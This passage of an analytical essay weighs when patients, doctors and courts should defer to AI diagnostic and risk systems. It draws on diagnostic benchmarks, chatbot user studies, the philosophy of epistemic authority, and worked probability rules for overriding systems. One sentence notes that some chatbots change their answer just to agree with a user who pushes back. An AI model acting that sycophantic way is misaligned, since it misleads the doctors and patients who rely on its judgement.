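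The choice of cases matters even more for most patients. The journal publishes these cases because they are hard and instructive, and every one ends in a diagnosis. Suppose one patient in 100 has an illness this puzzling. A 47-point advantage on those patients raises overall accuracy by less than half a point. If the system were half a point worse than doctors on the other 99, perhaps because it attributed ordinary colds to rare diseases, its overall advantage would disappear. The test includes no people with colds, so it can't rule this out.

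A second Microsoft test, on patients admitted through US emergency departments, is closer to everyday medicine. 박 reports that MAI-DxO was right in 80% of those cases and doctors in 47%. The gap is smaller than on the journal's puzzles but still large. Microsoft has also begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should be better evidence than either test.

Another system, MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, alongside a new study of AMIE. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), both systems did at least as well as doctors. MIRA works through emergency cases in a simulated hospital records system. An early version of its test used 574 past hospital visits, each with one of eight diagnoses, that researchers had picked by hand from a much larger set of records. It took the diagnosis at discharge as the right answer. The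 test left out patients with several illnesses or vague complaints, who are common in emergency departments. An 80-year-old with heart failure, diabetes and a new dizzy spell therefore learns little from MIRA's average performance.

### When members of the public ask the questions

In all of Microsoft's cases, a professional or an AI chose the questions and interpreted the answers, but a patient at home does much of this herself. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how well people manage this. Whyte cites the study against the essay.

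Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios about someone with a medical problem. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots:

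| | Chatbots alone | People using the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The people using chatbots did no better than the control group on either question. Although the chatbots identified the relevant condition nearly every time, participants got no measurable benefit from using one instead of a search engine. The second row also shows that the chatbots, even when given all the facts, chose the right level of care only a little more than half the time, and for someone at home that is often the decision that matters.

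Emanuel and Baker-Butler call it "just a bad study". They argue that the participants were intermediaries who had to retell someone else's case, rather than patients. A participant might read that a person had the worst headache of their life but tell the chatbot about a "bad headache". A real patient would know how bad the headache was and say so.

That explains only part of the gap. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, about twice as often as participants named one in their final answers. Much of the loss therefore occurred because participants didn't pick a good suggestion the chatbot had made, often among several others. Real patients also have to choose between suggestions. They know their own symptoms better than the participants did, but they may not know which ones matter, and they may be frightened or in pain.

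A simple model shows why an individual user doesn't get the system's average performance. Let g be the share of users who mention the important facts. Let s₁ be the chance that the chatbot suggests the right condition if it has those facts, and s₀ the chance if it doesn't. Let u be the share of right suggestions that users accept. If users never find the answer without the chatbot, the share who end up with the right condition is

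u × [g × s₁ + (1 − g) × s₀].

With g at two thirds, s₁ at 95%, s₀ at 20% and u at one half, the result is 35%, close to what Bean and colleagues found. These inputs are invented, but they show how different two users of the same chatbot can be:

| | Accepts every right suggestion | Accepts half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the important facts | 95% | 48% |
| Leaves them out | 20% | 10% |

A test of the chatbot alone measures only s₁, and the 35% average for users doesn't match the chances of any of these four people. To estimate her own chances, a patient has to consider how well she describes her symptoms and what she does with the chatbot's answer.

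The three chatbots in the study date from 2024 and are far behind today's models. A newer chatbot may ask better follow-up questions, which would raise g, or state its main conclusion more clearly, which would raise u. The gap may well be smaller now, but higher scores on written cases wouldn't show that, so researchers need to repeat the experiment with current models and real patients.

### Doctors who use AI

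Most patients see a doctor who already uses AI, so they aren't choosing between the two. The essay's claim that this makes care worse than AI alone rests largely on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, human-AI teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams tended to do better than both when the human was better than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was better. Medical Economics also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies with a similar result.

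Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the teams did better than humans alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. This comparison matters more to the many patients who can only choose between a doctor who uses AI and one who doesn't, and it favours the doctor who does. The first comparison is more relevant to a patient who could hand her care to the AI. The experiments predate most of today's language models, so they are better evidence about how people combine advice than about what current systems can do.

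A person who performs worse than an AI can sometimes still improve its results. The essay uses chess to argue otherwise, but its own dates support this point. An unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and according to the essay, computers had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017. For some of the time in between, people who always lost to the computer could still improve its play.

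Trials differ on whether doctors with a chatbot do as well as the chatbot alone. In one trial, GPT-4 alone scored 15.5 points higher on diagnostic cases than doctors with conventional resources, yet giving doctors GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their reasoning. In a later trial about how to manage patients after diagnosis, doctors with a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. Mitchell (2025) adds in *Better Together* that these doctors spent longer on each case than colleagues without a chatbot. The extra time may have helped, but the two trials also tested different tasks.

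Doctors catch an AI's mistakes less reliably than patients might hope. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each spent 20 hours learning about AI and how to check what it tells them. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases. Those who got accurate AI advice in every case scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who got flawed advice in three of the cases scored 73.3%. If the other three cases were unaffected, the flawed advice lowered scores by an average of about 23 points in the cases where it appeared. In one of them, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing a test result that the doctors had never received.

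Bihorac also describes an American study in which 457 clinicians judged cases of respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI. As explained earlier, radiologists can make mistakes even when the AI has not been deliberately biased, because they treat its evidence as independent of their own.

### Keeping the opinions separate

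A patient can avoid some of this by getting the doctor's opinion before the doctor sees the AI's. Suppose the question is whether she has appendicitis. The AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They agree in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, and when they agree they are right 97% of the time. In the other 26%, the AI is right only 69% of the time.

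The AI's answer is still more likely to be right when the doctor disagrees, so always following the AI gives 90% accuracy, the same as never asking the doctor. But the patient learns from the doctor's opinion whether her own case is safe or doubtful, which she couldn't learn from the AI's average accuracy. A scan may well be worth having if the AI's answer is 69% likely to be right, even if it isn't worth having at 97%.

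A second independent doctor can change the answer. If the patient follows the majority of the AI and two doctors who are each right 80% of the time, she gets the right answer in 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 92.8% of cases. In general, if the AI is right with probability a and each doctor with probability d, the two doctors together should outvote the AI when

[d / (1 − d)]² > a / (1 − a).

Each doctor must be right more than 75% of the time to be useful alongside an AI that is right 90% of the time, and about 91% of the time if the AI is right 99% of the time. Doctors can therefore remain useful for some time after the AI becomes more accurate than each of them, but not indefinitely.

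The calculation fails if the opinions aren't independent. If both doctors have read the AI's answer and simply accept it, the three opinions count as one, and the patient's chance of a right answer goes back to 90%. Her chance also falls, though by less, if everyone works from the same incomplete notes. A second doctor who takes the history again therefore helps more than one who reads the first doctor's summary.

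### What a patient can infer

The evidence for consulting an AI is strongest for a patient with a serious illness that several doctors have failed to explain. Her case resembles the ones in Microsoft's test, and she probably has detailed records to give the system. She doesn't need to defer to it. If the system suggests a disease that nobody has considered, a specialist can test for it, and a wrong suggestion does her little harm as long as the test is safe.

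Those scores are much less informative for a patient with new and ordinary symptoms. Her best evidence is the study of online visits, if she has the kind of simple complaint it covered. A patient with several chronic illnesses has less evidence to use, because the tests tend to leave out people like her. Better trials would help, but even if AI without a doctor did better in a trial, the results would only put bounds on the share of patients the AI harmed, as with the heart drugs.

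How far she can rely on a chatbot also depends on what it advises. Suppose 10% of people with her kind of chest pain have an emergency, and she thinks missing one is 50 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital. She should go if her risk is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the chatbot tells her to go, she loses at most an evening by following it. If it tells her to stay at home, she needs to know how often it misses emergencies.

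Suppose a patient in pain has a 10% chance of having an emergency. With all the facts, the chatbot recognises 95% of emergencies, and it correctly reassures 90% of patients who don't have one. If it reassures her, her risk is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.81) = 0.6%, and she can stay at home. But if she forgot to mention that the pain spreads to her arm, and the chatbot recognises only half of emergencies without that fact, her risk is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.81) = 5.8%, and she should seek emergency care. The chatbot's reply may look the same in both cases, so before she accepts its reassurance, she should ask what other information it needs and which symptoms would change its advice.

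## Whether to replace one's own judgement with the system's

A patient who has told a chatbot everything it needs may still disagree with its advice, and a doctor may look at a scan again and still see something that the AI rates as unlikely. This section is about a decider in that position, who disagrees with the system but knows that it is more reliable than she is on questions of this kind. Philosophers have long discussed the same problem with human experts, and they disagree about what the decider should do with her own reasons once she knows the expert's answer.

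### The track-record argument

Preemptionism is the view that a person should set her own reasons aside when she defers to an authority. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, divides it into two demands. If an authority disagrees with her, she should adopt its belief, and she should replace all her own reasons on the matter with the single reason that the authority believes it. An authority is someone in a much better position than she is to know about the subject, so a source that is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for a person who is right 78% of the time.

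The main argument for preemptionism comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and Linda Zagzebski later applied it to belief. Suppose you are wrong more often than the authority, and you compromise by making up your own mind first and then giving the authority's answer some extra weight. You will make mistakes only as often as the authority in cases where the extra weight leads you to adopt its answer, but as often as before in cases where you still disagree. You can match the authority's record only by giving your own view no weight.

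The doctor and the AI in the appendicitis example are right 80% and 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. In every 100 cases they disagree on 26, and the AI is right in 18 of those and the doctor in eight. If she always follows the AI, she gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, with no skill in choosing which half, she gains four right answers and loses nine, so she gets 85.

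Raz's argument relies heavily on the assumption that she has no other relevant information. If she kept her own answer in only six disagreements and was right in four of them, she would get 92 right, which is better than the AI. Jennifer Lackey, a critic of preemptionism, has suggested a similar policy of deferring unless you are certain that the authority is wrong.

Defenders of preemptionism reply that anyone who can reliably spot an authority's mistakes on a question is better placed than the authority to answer it, so it isn't an authority for her on that question. Constantin and Grundmann, whose reply Jäger discusses, give the example of an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson who looks up on a clear night and sees nothing doesn't have to defer, because looking is at least as good a method as the astronomer's. Jäger objects that the astronomer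 would then also lose authority over a layperson who looks up and does see the comet. That consequence seems less strange if authority depends on what the layperson knows at the time, since she no longer needs the astronomer's word once she has seen the comet.

The reply saves preemptionism but leaves it giving much less guidance. On this version, the doctor should defer wherever the system does better than she would, given everything she knows, but she still has to work out which cases those are.

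### Keeping your own reasons

Lackey, Jäger and Katherine Dormandy defend different forms of the total-evidence view, on which a person should weigh the authority's answer together with her other evidence. The answer may count for far more than that other evidence, but it doesn't replace it.

The simplest argument for this view is that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who calculated as a trainee pilot that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him, without explaining, that 5,500 feet was enough and that he should go another way. Jäger takes the story to suggest that the trainee had good reasons which the instructor hadn't considered. But Bocheński followed the instructor, and he was probably right to, since a good reason that an expert has overlooked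 may still be too weak to change the answer.

Dormandy uses probabilities to argue that an authority's opinion and another reason for the same belief together support it better than the opinion does alone, if the reason is logically independent of the opinion. But logical independence isn't enough. If a forecaster has already made full use of a barometer reading, you learn nothing more about the weather by looking at the same barometer once you have the forecast.

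Preemptionists say you double count a reason if you add it to the belief of an authority who has already considered it. Jäger answers that you can add the two because the reason is different from the fact that the authority believes something partly because of it. They are different, but it doesn't follow that the reason makes the belief any more likely to be true once you have counted the authority's view. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment often went wrong by treating overlapping evidence as new.

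### When your own evidence makes no further difference

Both sides are right about some cases, and there is a formal test for telling which. Let A be the claim in question, x the probability that the system gives it, and E the decider's own evidence. She should adopt the system's figure as her own if

P(A | system gives x, E) = P(A | system gives x) = x.

The first equality requires that her own evidence makes no further difference once she knows the system's figure. The second requires the system to be calibrated on cases like this one. If both hold, preemptionism and the total-evidence view give the same answer.

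To apply the test, she needs to know what information the system has already used. For a simple score, she can read the list of inputs. For a more complicated system, an explanation may help, which gives a practical use to the "Socratic" authority proposed in Jäger's earlier paper, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*. This kind of authority helps people see how much weight their own reasons deserve instead of asking them to drop those reasons.

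If her evidence does add something, she can combine it with the system's answer by using odds. Suppose the system gives a 95% chance that a mole is harmless, which is odds of 19 to 1. A doctor who has examined the patient has evidence that the system lacks, and it points towards cancer. As in the chest X-ray experiment, its strength is how many times more likely it is if the mole is cancerous than if it is harmless. If her evidence is independent of the system's, apart from both depending on the truth, she divides the odds by that number:

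| How strongly her evidence favours cancer | Chance that the mole is harmless |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 90% |
| 5 to 1 | 79% |
| 19 to 1 | 50% |
| 50 to 1 | 28% |

Suppose the system puts the chance that a mole is cancerous at 5%. The doctor's own evidence would have to favour cancer by more than 19 to 1 to make cancer the likelier answer, but much weaker evidence can change what she does. If she thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, she should order a biopsy when the chance of cancer is above 10%. Evidence that favours cancer by just over 2 to 1 raises the chance from 5% to above 10%. A doctor who uses all her evidence would then order the biopsy, while a strict preemptionist, who goes by the system's figure alone, would not.

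A person can easily overestimate the strength of their own evidence. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain infection, the system gives this patient a 95% chance of having it, and the doctor would have given 5% after her own examination. Settling on 50% because the two opinions look equally strong would give her examination too much weight. Her 5% mostly reflects how uncommon the infection is, which the system's figure already takes into account. Her examination only lowered the odds of infection from 1:9 to 1:19, a factor of about two. Dividing the system's odds of 19:1 by that factor gives 9:1, so the patient still has a 90% chance of being infected.

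Weighing the odds also answers a well-known objection to preemptionism, in which a trusted doctor one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. Zagzebski answers that the patient should stop treating the doctor as her authority. The patient doesn't need a special rule to reach that conclusion. However good the doctor's record is, the evidence that 4,000 pills would harm her is far stronger, and the doctor is much more likely to have made a writing error than to be prescribing a new treatment.

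### Real and imagined broken legs

Meehl's professor with the broken leg, from the first section, is an exception of the same kind. The table gives odds of 9 to 1 that he will go to the cinema. Suppose his leg is 200 times as likely to be in plaster on a Friday when he stays at home as on a Friday when he goes. Learning that it is in plaster then lowers the chance that he goes to about 4%. Nobody has to trust the observer's intuition, because anyone can see the plaster and knows why it matters.

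Even a good hunch is rarely strong enough to justify reversing an answer that a system is 95% sure of. Suppose the system gives 1,000 such answers and 950 are right. A doctor feels that a case is different in 30 of the 50 cases where the system is wrong, and in 5% of the 950 where it is right, which is about 48. That would be an impressive talent, since the feeling is 12 times as common when the system is wrong. But when she has the feeling, the system is still right 61% of the time. Reversing its answer would make sense only if she had the feeling in fewer than 30 of the 950 cases.

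This helps explain why people see broken legs too often. They remember the times when the feeling was right, and may not notice how many ordinary cases also produced it. Meehl drew attention to this risk in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. There was much more evidence by 1996, when he wrote in a new preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of 136 studies found clinicians more accurate than statistical methods. Those studies compared whole sets of predictions, so they don't show directly how clinicians would do if they saw the statistical answer and departed from it only occasionally. The bail study comes closer to testing this, and about 90% of the judges in it did worse than the algorithm they were overriding.

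On yes-or-no questions, a person can check whether she overrides the system too often without knowing which of her overrides were mistakes. An override can be right only if the system is wrong. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and she overrides it in more than 10%, most of her overrides must be wrong, even if she catches every one of its mistakes. She would do better never to override it.

### Lange's four exceptions

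Someone who rejects preemptionism still has to decide how much weight to give an expert's opinion. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) treats this question as open. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) proposes an answer for AI systems.

Lange thinks that the usual objections to preemptionism apply even more strongly to AI. Users who know that a system has an excellent record may assume that it has considered their reasons when it hasn't. Human experts hesitate or contradict themselves when a question is beyond their expertise, but an AI may give no such sign. And if a doctor replaces her own reasons with an unexplained answer, she is left with no reasons she understands. These objections are weaker against a system that gives calibrated probabilities or can explain its answers.

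Under Lange's rule, the user withholds deference, or reconsiders it, if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees with it.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

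Otherwise she defers. Lange presents this as a total-evidence view, but the last step is close to preemptionism, because the person's own reasons play no part when none of the conditions holds. That seems sensible, since in most of those cases her evidence would make no further difference.

The rule is more useful for deciding when a doctor should stop deferring automatically than for deciding what she should do next. Suppose researchers have tested an AI only on adults and the patient is a child. The AI may be right 80% of the time instead of 95%, but a doctor who rarely treats children may be right only 70% of the time. If she follows her own view, children will be worse off on average. Evidence that a system is biased isn't always a reason to prefer her own view either. If a score gives a 30% risk to a group of patients of whom 20% fall ill, she can correct the estimate to 20% and keep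 using the score.

The third condition has a more definite consequence, because when two equally accurate systems disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, and over many such disagreements each is right half the time. This holds however similar their training was. Even weak evidence of her own may then be enough to choose between them, as long as neither system has already used it.

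The fourth condition is the hardest to apply because it is so easy to meet. Almost every doctor knows something about a patient that the AI doesn't, and most of it hardly matters. Lange's wording asks whether the evidence is new to the system but sets no minimum for how strong it must be. Suppose an AI reads an X-ray of a leg and gives a 95% chance that there is no fracture, while the doctor suspects that there is one. Preemptionism, the total-evidence view and Lange's rule then compare as follows, with percentages for the chance that there is no fracture:

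| Why she suspects a fracture | Preemptionism | Total-evidence view | Lange's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shadow that the AI has already taken fully into account | 95% | 95% | Defer, so 95% |
| The patient can't stand on the leg, which the AI doesn't know (3 to 1 in favour of a fracture) | 95% | 86% | Withhold deference |
| The X-ray shows the other leg | The AI is no authority here | Ignore the AI's figure | Withhold deference |

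Lange's rule treats the second and third rows alike, although the doctor should still rely heavily on the AI in one and ignore it in the other. Strict preemptionism gets the second row wrong because it leaves out a relevant fact. For such cases, the philosopher Adam Elga has suggested adopting the probability that the expert would give if the expert also had your extra evidence, which keeps most of the benefit of deferring. You often have to guess that probability for a human expert, but you may be able to give an AI the missing fact and run it again, as Lange also suggests. This works only if the system can use the fact, and some chatbots may change their answer just to agree with a user who pushes back, in which case the second answer gives the doctor little information.

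Lange also argues that the rule would help experts maintain their skills, because they would have to keep looking for reasons not to defer. That is a good reason for a hospital to make its doctors practise, but not for today's patient to accept a less accurate answer. Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for an authority, but a system can fall short of that standard and still be more accurate than the person who has to decide.

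### Why people expect to be exceptions

Psychologists have found reasons to distrust the feeling that a system doesn't apply to one's own case. One is what Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named "algorithm aversion". People discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms the human alternative (summarised in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026).

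A single mistake should usually change one's trust in a system very little. If a system was right in 95 of its last 100 cases and gets the next one wrong, its record falls from 95% to 94%. The kind of mistake can matter more, as in the reports of robotaxis driving into floodwater.

Another reason is the belief that one's own case is unique. In experiments on medical AI, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge (2019) found that people resisted it partly because they expected it to neglect what was special about them. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more, and the resistance disappeared when the care was for somebody else. A patient can use that last result to check her reasoning. If she would send a stranger with the same symptoms and history to the AI, she needs to say what makes her case different, beyond being unique, since the stranger is unique too.

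People don't always favour their own judgement. Lee and colleagues also cite experiments in which laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person, and studies of people who missed a system's errors although they had the information to catch them. A person therefore can't correct her judgement just by assuming that she is too suspicious of machines.

Experts may also have good reasons to ignore a score. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. With each application, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10, produced by one of two models chosen at random. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. Showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one did not meaningfully change an applicant's chance of admission.

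The officers may have had good reason to ignore the scores, which predicted whether the university would admit the applicant, based on its past decisions. The officers had the same academic records as the models, plus essays and recommendation letters that the models didn't use. Because they had read the whole file, they may have learned nothing more from a rough prediction of what people like them would decide. Admissions decisions also have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether ignoring the scores made the decisions better or worse.

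### Knowing that you are not the average reasoner

A person who has read about these biases may conclude that other people see too many exceptions but that she doesn't. In 2017, Gregory Lewis, who works on biological risks, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a dispute about "epistemic modesty", in which the main issue is whether she can know this.

Lewis defends a strong form of modesty, in which you give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other person who is equally well placed to judge. In his main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's arguments. Adam gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak and Beatrice gives 40%. An outsider who knew only this would settle on 60%, having no reason to favour either of them. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since the right answer can't depend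 on which of them you are.

If the other party is better placed than you, you should move further towards their view. Lewis compares a layperson and an expert to a sundial and an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds practically no information about the time, so Lewis's advice matches the formal test in this case. But if the sundial casts a sharp shadow when the clock shows midnight, even this poor instrument is good enough to show that the clock must be wrong.

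Lewis allows for such evidence but wants people to discount it. On this view, someone who thinks they have noticed something the experts missed should estimate what the experts would conclude if told, then tell them and find out. If the experts hardly change their minds, the evidence was probably weaker than it seemed. This is close to Elga's proposal but adds the step of checking the estimate.

Yudkowsky objects that modesty makes people ignore what they know about themselves. Suppose you have learned to avoid a common error. On his reading, a modest person should disregard this and ask only how reliable people are who believe they reason well, a group that includes cranks. He argues that the same rule would give absurd results elsewhere. People spend about a third of their time asleep, and dreamers usually don't realise they are dreaming. If you could use only the fact that you seem to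 be awake, you would have to accept a one-in-three chance that you are dreaming. But you can tell you are awake, even though a dreamer would wrongly say the same.

This is the reference class problem again, applied to the person who is judging. Lewis puts her in a broad class, while Yudkowsky lets her use a narrower one. How much weight the narrower class deserves depends on how much more common its defining feature is among people who are right than among people who are wrong. A drunk driver may feel sober, but a driver who has drunk nothing all day can still know that she is sober. Feeling like a skilled driver is much weaker evidence, and even a clean record usually isn't enough, as the section on robotaxis showed.

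An invented example shows how better evidence could change whether a doctor should defer. Suppose one doctor in ten improves on a system by overriding it, and six in ten, including all the good ones, believe they do. A doctor whose only evidence is her own belief has a one-in-six chance of being right. Suppose she then passes a test that 80% of the good ones pass but only 10% of the others. Her odds rise from 1:5 to 8:5, which is about a 62% chance. If overriding raises the good doctors' accuracy by as much as it lowers the others', she should have deferred before the test and can reasonably override after it.

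In practice Lewis and Yudkowsky are closer than their arguments suggest. Yudkowsky describes a disagreement with a colleague, Anna Salamon, about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they can't get back. He wanted to write a careful script first, and she wanted to improvise a class and see what happened. The script took about two months and failed. He had overruled her advice because he thought he was the better judge. Because of this, he became much more reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. In *Living in an Inadequate World* he also warns that a sloppy reasoner who looks for failure among experts will find it everywhere, "whether or not it's there", which is the same mistake as seeing too many broken legs.

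Lewis and Yudkowsky still differ about how often a careful person is an exception. Lewis's impression is that even people known for being right against the consensus are wrong more often than not when they oppose it, so their dissent should make everyone less confident in the consensus but not replace it. Yudkowsky replies that he hasn't seen modest people do better than others. Neither offers a measured track record. They also aren't always discussing the same claim. When Lewis posted his essay on the forum LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, a commenter worried that readers would think Yudkowsky was criticising only this strong version of modesty.

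A person who disagrees with an AI often has an advantage over someone who disagrees with economists about the minimum wage, because she may soon find out who was right. She can keep the kind of record Meehl described, writing down her own answer before she sees the system's and later counting how often she was right when they disagreed. If she is right in 60% of disagreements, she needs about 100 of them to be fairly sure that the true figure is above half. At the rate in the appendicitis example, that would take nearly 400 cases. She can also count the disagreements in which she had a specific new fact separately from those in which she had only a feeling, since her judgement may be worth listening to only when she had such a fact.

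She doesn't have to act on her own answers while she collects this record. Lewis recommends keeping two probabilities, one for how things look to you and one that also takes account of what others think. You report the first, so that other people can use it as independent evidence, and act on the second. This also answers Lewis's own worry about modesty, that if everybody deferred without looking at the evidence, nobody would discover the experts' mistakes. If a doctor follows the AI's reading but files her own alongside it, her hospital has a way to find the cases that the AI gets wrong.

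## Deployment rules for people and groups who do better without the system

A hospital that collects its doctors' own readings alongside the AI's still has to use them to set a rule for everyone, including doctors who overrate themselves. This section covers rules chosen by a hospital, court or regulator. The particular person is anyone who would do better without the system, whether they make the decisions or the decisions are about them.

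### Six possible rules

We can compare six rules using the example from the first section. The system is right in 94% of common cases, which make up four fifths of the total, and in 74% of uncommon ones. One fifth of the deciders are right in 95% of cases of either kind and the others in 82.5%, so humans average 85%.

| Rule | Accuracy | Who gains | Who loses | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
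| The system decides everything | 90.0% | Most subjects with common cases | Subjects with uncommon cases | Average results for system and humans |
| Anyone may override | 88.6% | The best deciders and their subjects | Subjects of deciders who override too often | None in advance |
| Only deciders with a proven record may override | 91.0% | The best deciders and their subjects | Good deciders with too few cases to prove it | A long record for each decider |
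| Humans decide uncommon cases | 92.2% | Subjects with uncommon cases | Subjects whose cases the institution missorts | Results for system and humans in each kind of case |
| No use of the system in untested groups | 92.2% | Untested groups it would serve badly | Untested groups it would serve well | The system's results in each group |
| Subjects may ask for a human | 90.4% | Exceptions who ask | Exceptions who don't ask, and others who ask by mistake | A way to judge requests |

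These figures depend on how people behave. With free overrides, we assume that everyone decides all the uncommon cases and half of the common ones themselves. The best deciders' subjects then get the right answer 94.6% of the time, but everyone else's subjects get it 87.1% of the time, which is worse than full automation. If only proven deciders may override, the best fifth decide everything themselves and the others follow the system. In the last row, half of the subjects with uncommon cases and a tenth of the others ask for a human, and all of them get one.

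Barring the system from untested groups works well here only because the untested cases are the uncommon ones, and the system happens to do poorly on those. If it were right in 95% of them, the ban would lower accuracy by two points. Unlike routing by type of case, a ban doesn't require anyone to know how well humans do. It also gives the system's maker a reason to pay for the missing tests, though a weak one if the group is small.

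Combining two of the rules gives the best result. If the best fifth of deciders take all the uncommon cases, which are also a fifth of the total, accuracy rises to 94.2%. But the institution then has to know who its best deciders are and which cases are uncommon.

### What it costs to prove an exception

Suppose a court lets a judge override a risk score only if she can show that she does better than the score. If the score's misconduct rate is p and hers differs from it by d, the number of decisions she needs is about

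n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d².

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of finding a real one. With misconduct at 16%, it takes about 420 decisions to show a difference of 5 percentage points and about 1,830 to show one of 2.4 points, the average gap in the bail study.

Only released defendants count towards these totals. The judges in that study released about 145 defendants each per year, so a judge would need nearly three years to prove an advantage of 5 points and more than twelve to prove one of 2.4 points. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they assume the score's misconduct rate is known exactly, when researchers have to estimate it.

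If ten judges in 100 are 5 points better than the score and the other 90 only match it, about eight of the ten would pass the test after 420 decisions each, along with about two of the others by luck. If the ten were only 2.4 points better, fewer than three of them would pass. The court therefore has to decide whether judges may override the score before there is proof either way. Requiring them to pass first would prevent most of the slightly better judges from ever overriding, while allowing overrides until a judge is proved worse would let most of the slightly worse ones continue for years. Where 90% of judges do worse than the score, as in the bail study, requiring proof first does less harm.

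A hospital can often use fewer cases by comparing the doctor with the AI on the same patients, provided a later test reveals the right diagnosis whatever she decided. Only the cases in which exactly one of them is right affect the comparison, and their share of all cases roughly replaces p(1 − p) in the formula. If that share is 5%, detecting an advantage of 2.4 points takes about 680 patients.

Testing whole rules against each other is also expensive. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024) describes an experiment that avoids testing every rule separately. In the first round, 1,500 people each judge 30 statements as true or false, after seeing an AI's probability that each statement is true. This gives a curve V(x), the accuracy of people who see a probability of x. The AI should decide alone wherever its accuracy,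 the larger of x and 1 − x, is higher than V(x). For example, the AI should decide if it gives 90% and people who see that figure are right 87% of the time, but people should decide if it gives 60% and they are right 75% of the time.

The researchers can use this one curve to predict the results of many rules, including rules that hide part of the AI's forecast so that people keep checking for themselves. The predictions fail if the curve changes with the rule, so 2,000 people test four rules in a second round. Even with 20,000 judgements per rule, the experiment can reliably detect only differences of 1.4 points or more.

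### Pooling records and setting expiry dates

A court can learn more from a short record by pooling it with the records of other judges. The pooled estimate of a judge's advantage over the score is

w × (her own measured advantage) + (1 − w) × (the average judge's advantage),

where w = n / (n + p(1 − p)/s²) and s is the standard deviation of the true differences between judges. In the bail study the average judge was 2.4 points worse than the score and about one in ten was better, which implies an s of about 1.9 points if the differences follow a normal distribution. A judge with 420 decisions then gets a w of 0.53. If her record looks 3 points better than the score, her estimated advantage is only 0.53 × 3 − 0.47 × 2.4, or about half a point. She has to look more than 2.1 points better before she is more likely than not to be better at all.

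Pooling in this way is fair on average but hard on a judge who really is unusual, since it pulls her estimate towards those of colleagues she doesn't resemble. The court could instead pool by the reason for the override. If 62 judges each overrode the score to release 30 people because the file contained someone else's convictions, the court would have 1,860 decisions, enough to detect a 2.4-point difference. It could then allow every judge to override for that reason. This works only if most judges use the reason about equally well, and if they don't start giving it for overrides they wanted to make anyway.

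A judge's proof that she outperforms the score also goes out of date as the score improves. If the score's misconduct rate fell by one point a year, a judge who started 5 points better would be only about 2 points better by the time she had proved her advantage. A judge who started 2.4 points better would fall behind the score about ten years before she could finish her proof. A certificate should therefore name the version of the system that the judge beat and expire when the institution replaces that version.

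But if every update resets the count, and updates come every year, no judge will ever reach 420 decisions. Hospitals can partly avoid this by keeping the original scans and running them through the new version. Doctors' earlier readings then still count, as long as the doctors didn't see the old system's answer first. Restrictions on the system need expiry dates too. A ban on using an AI for children should end when tests show that the current version reads children's scans better than the available doctors do.

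### Keeping people in practice

Routing depends on people staying accurate on the cases they keep. In the example, humans beat the system by 11 points on uncommon cases. If deciding only a fifth as many cases made them 11 points less accurate, routing would gain nothing. A hospital that compared doctors with the system only before it introduced routing wouldn't notice this decline, because the doctors were still reading every case at that point.

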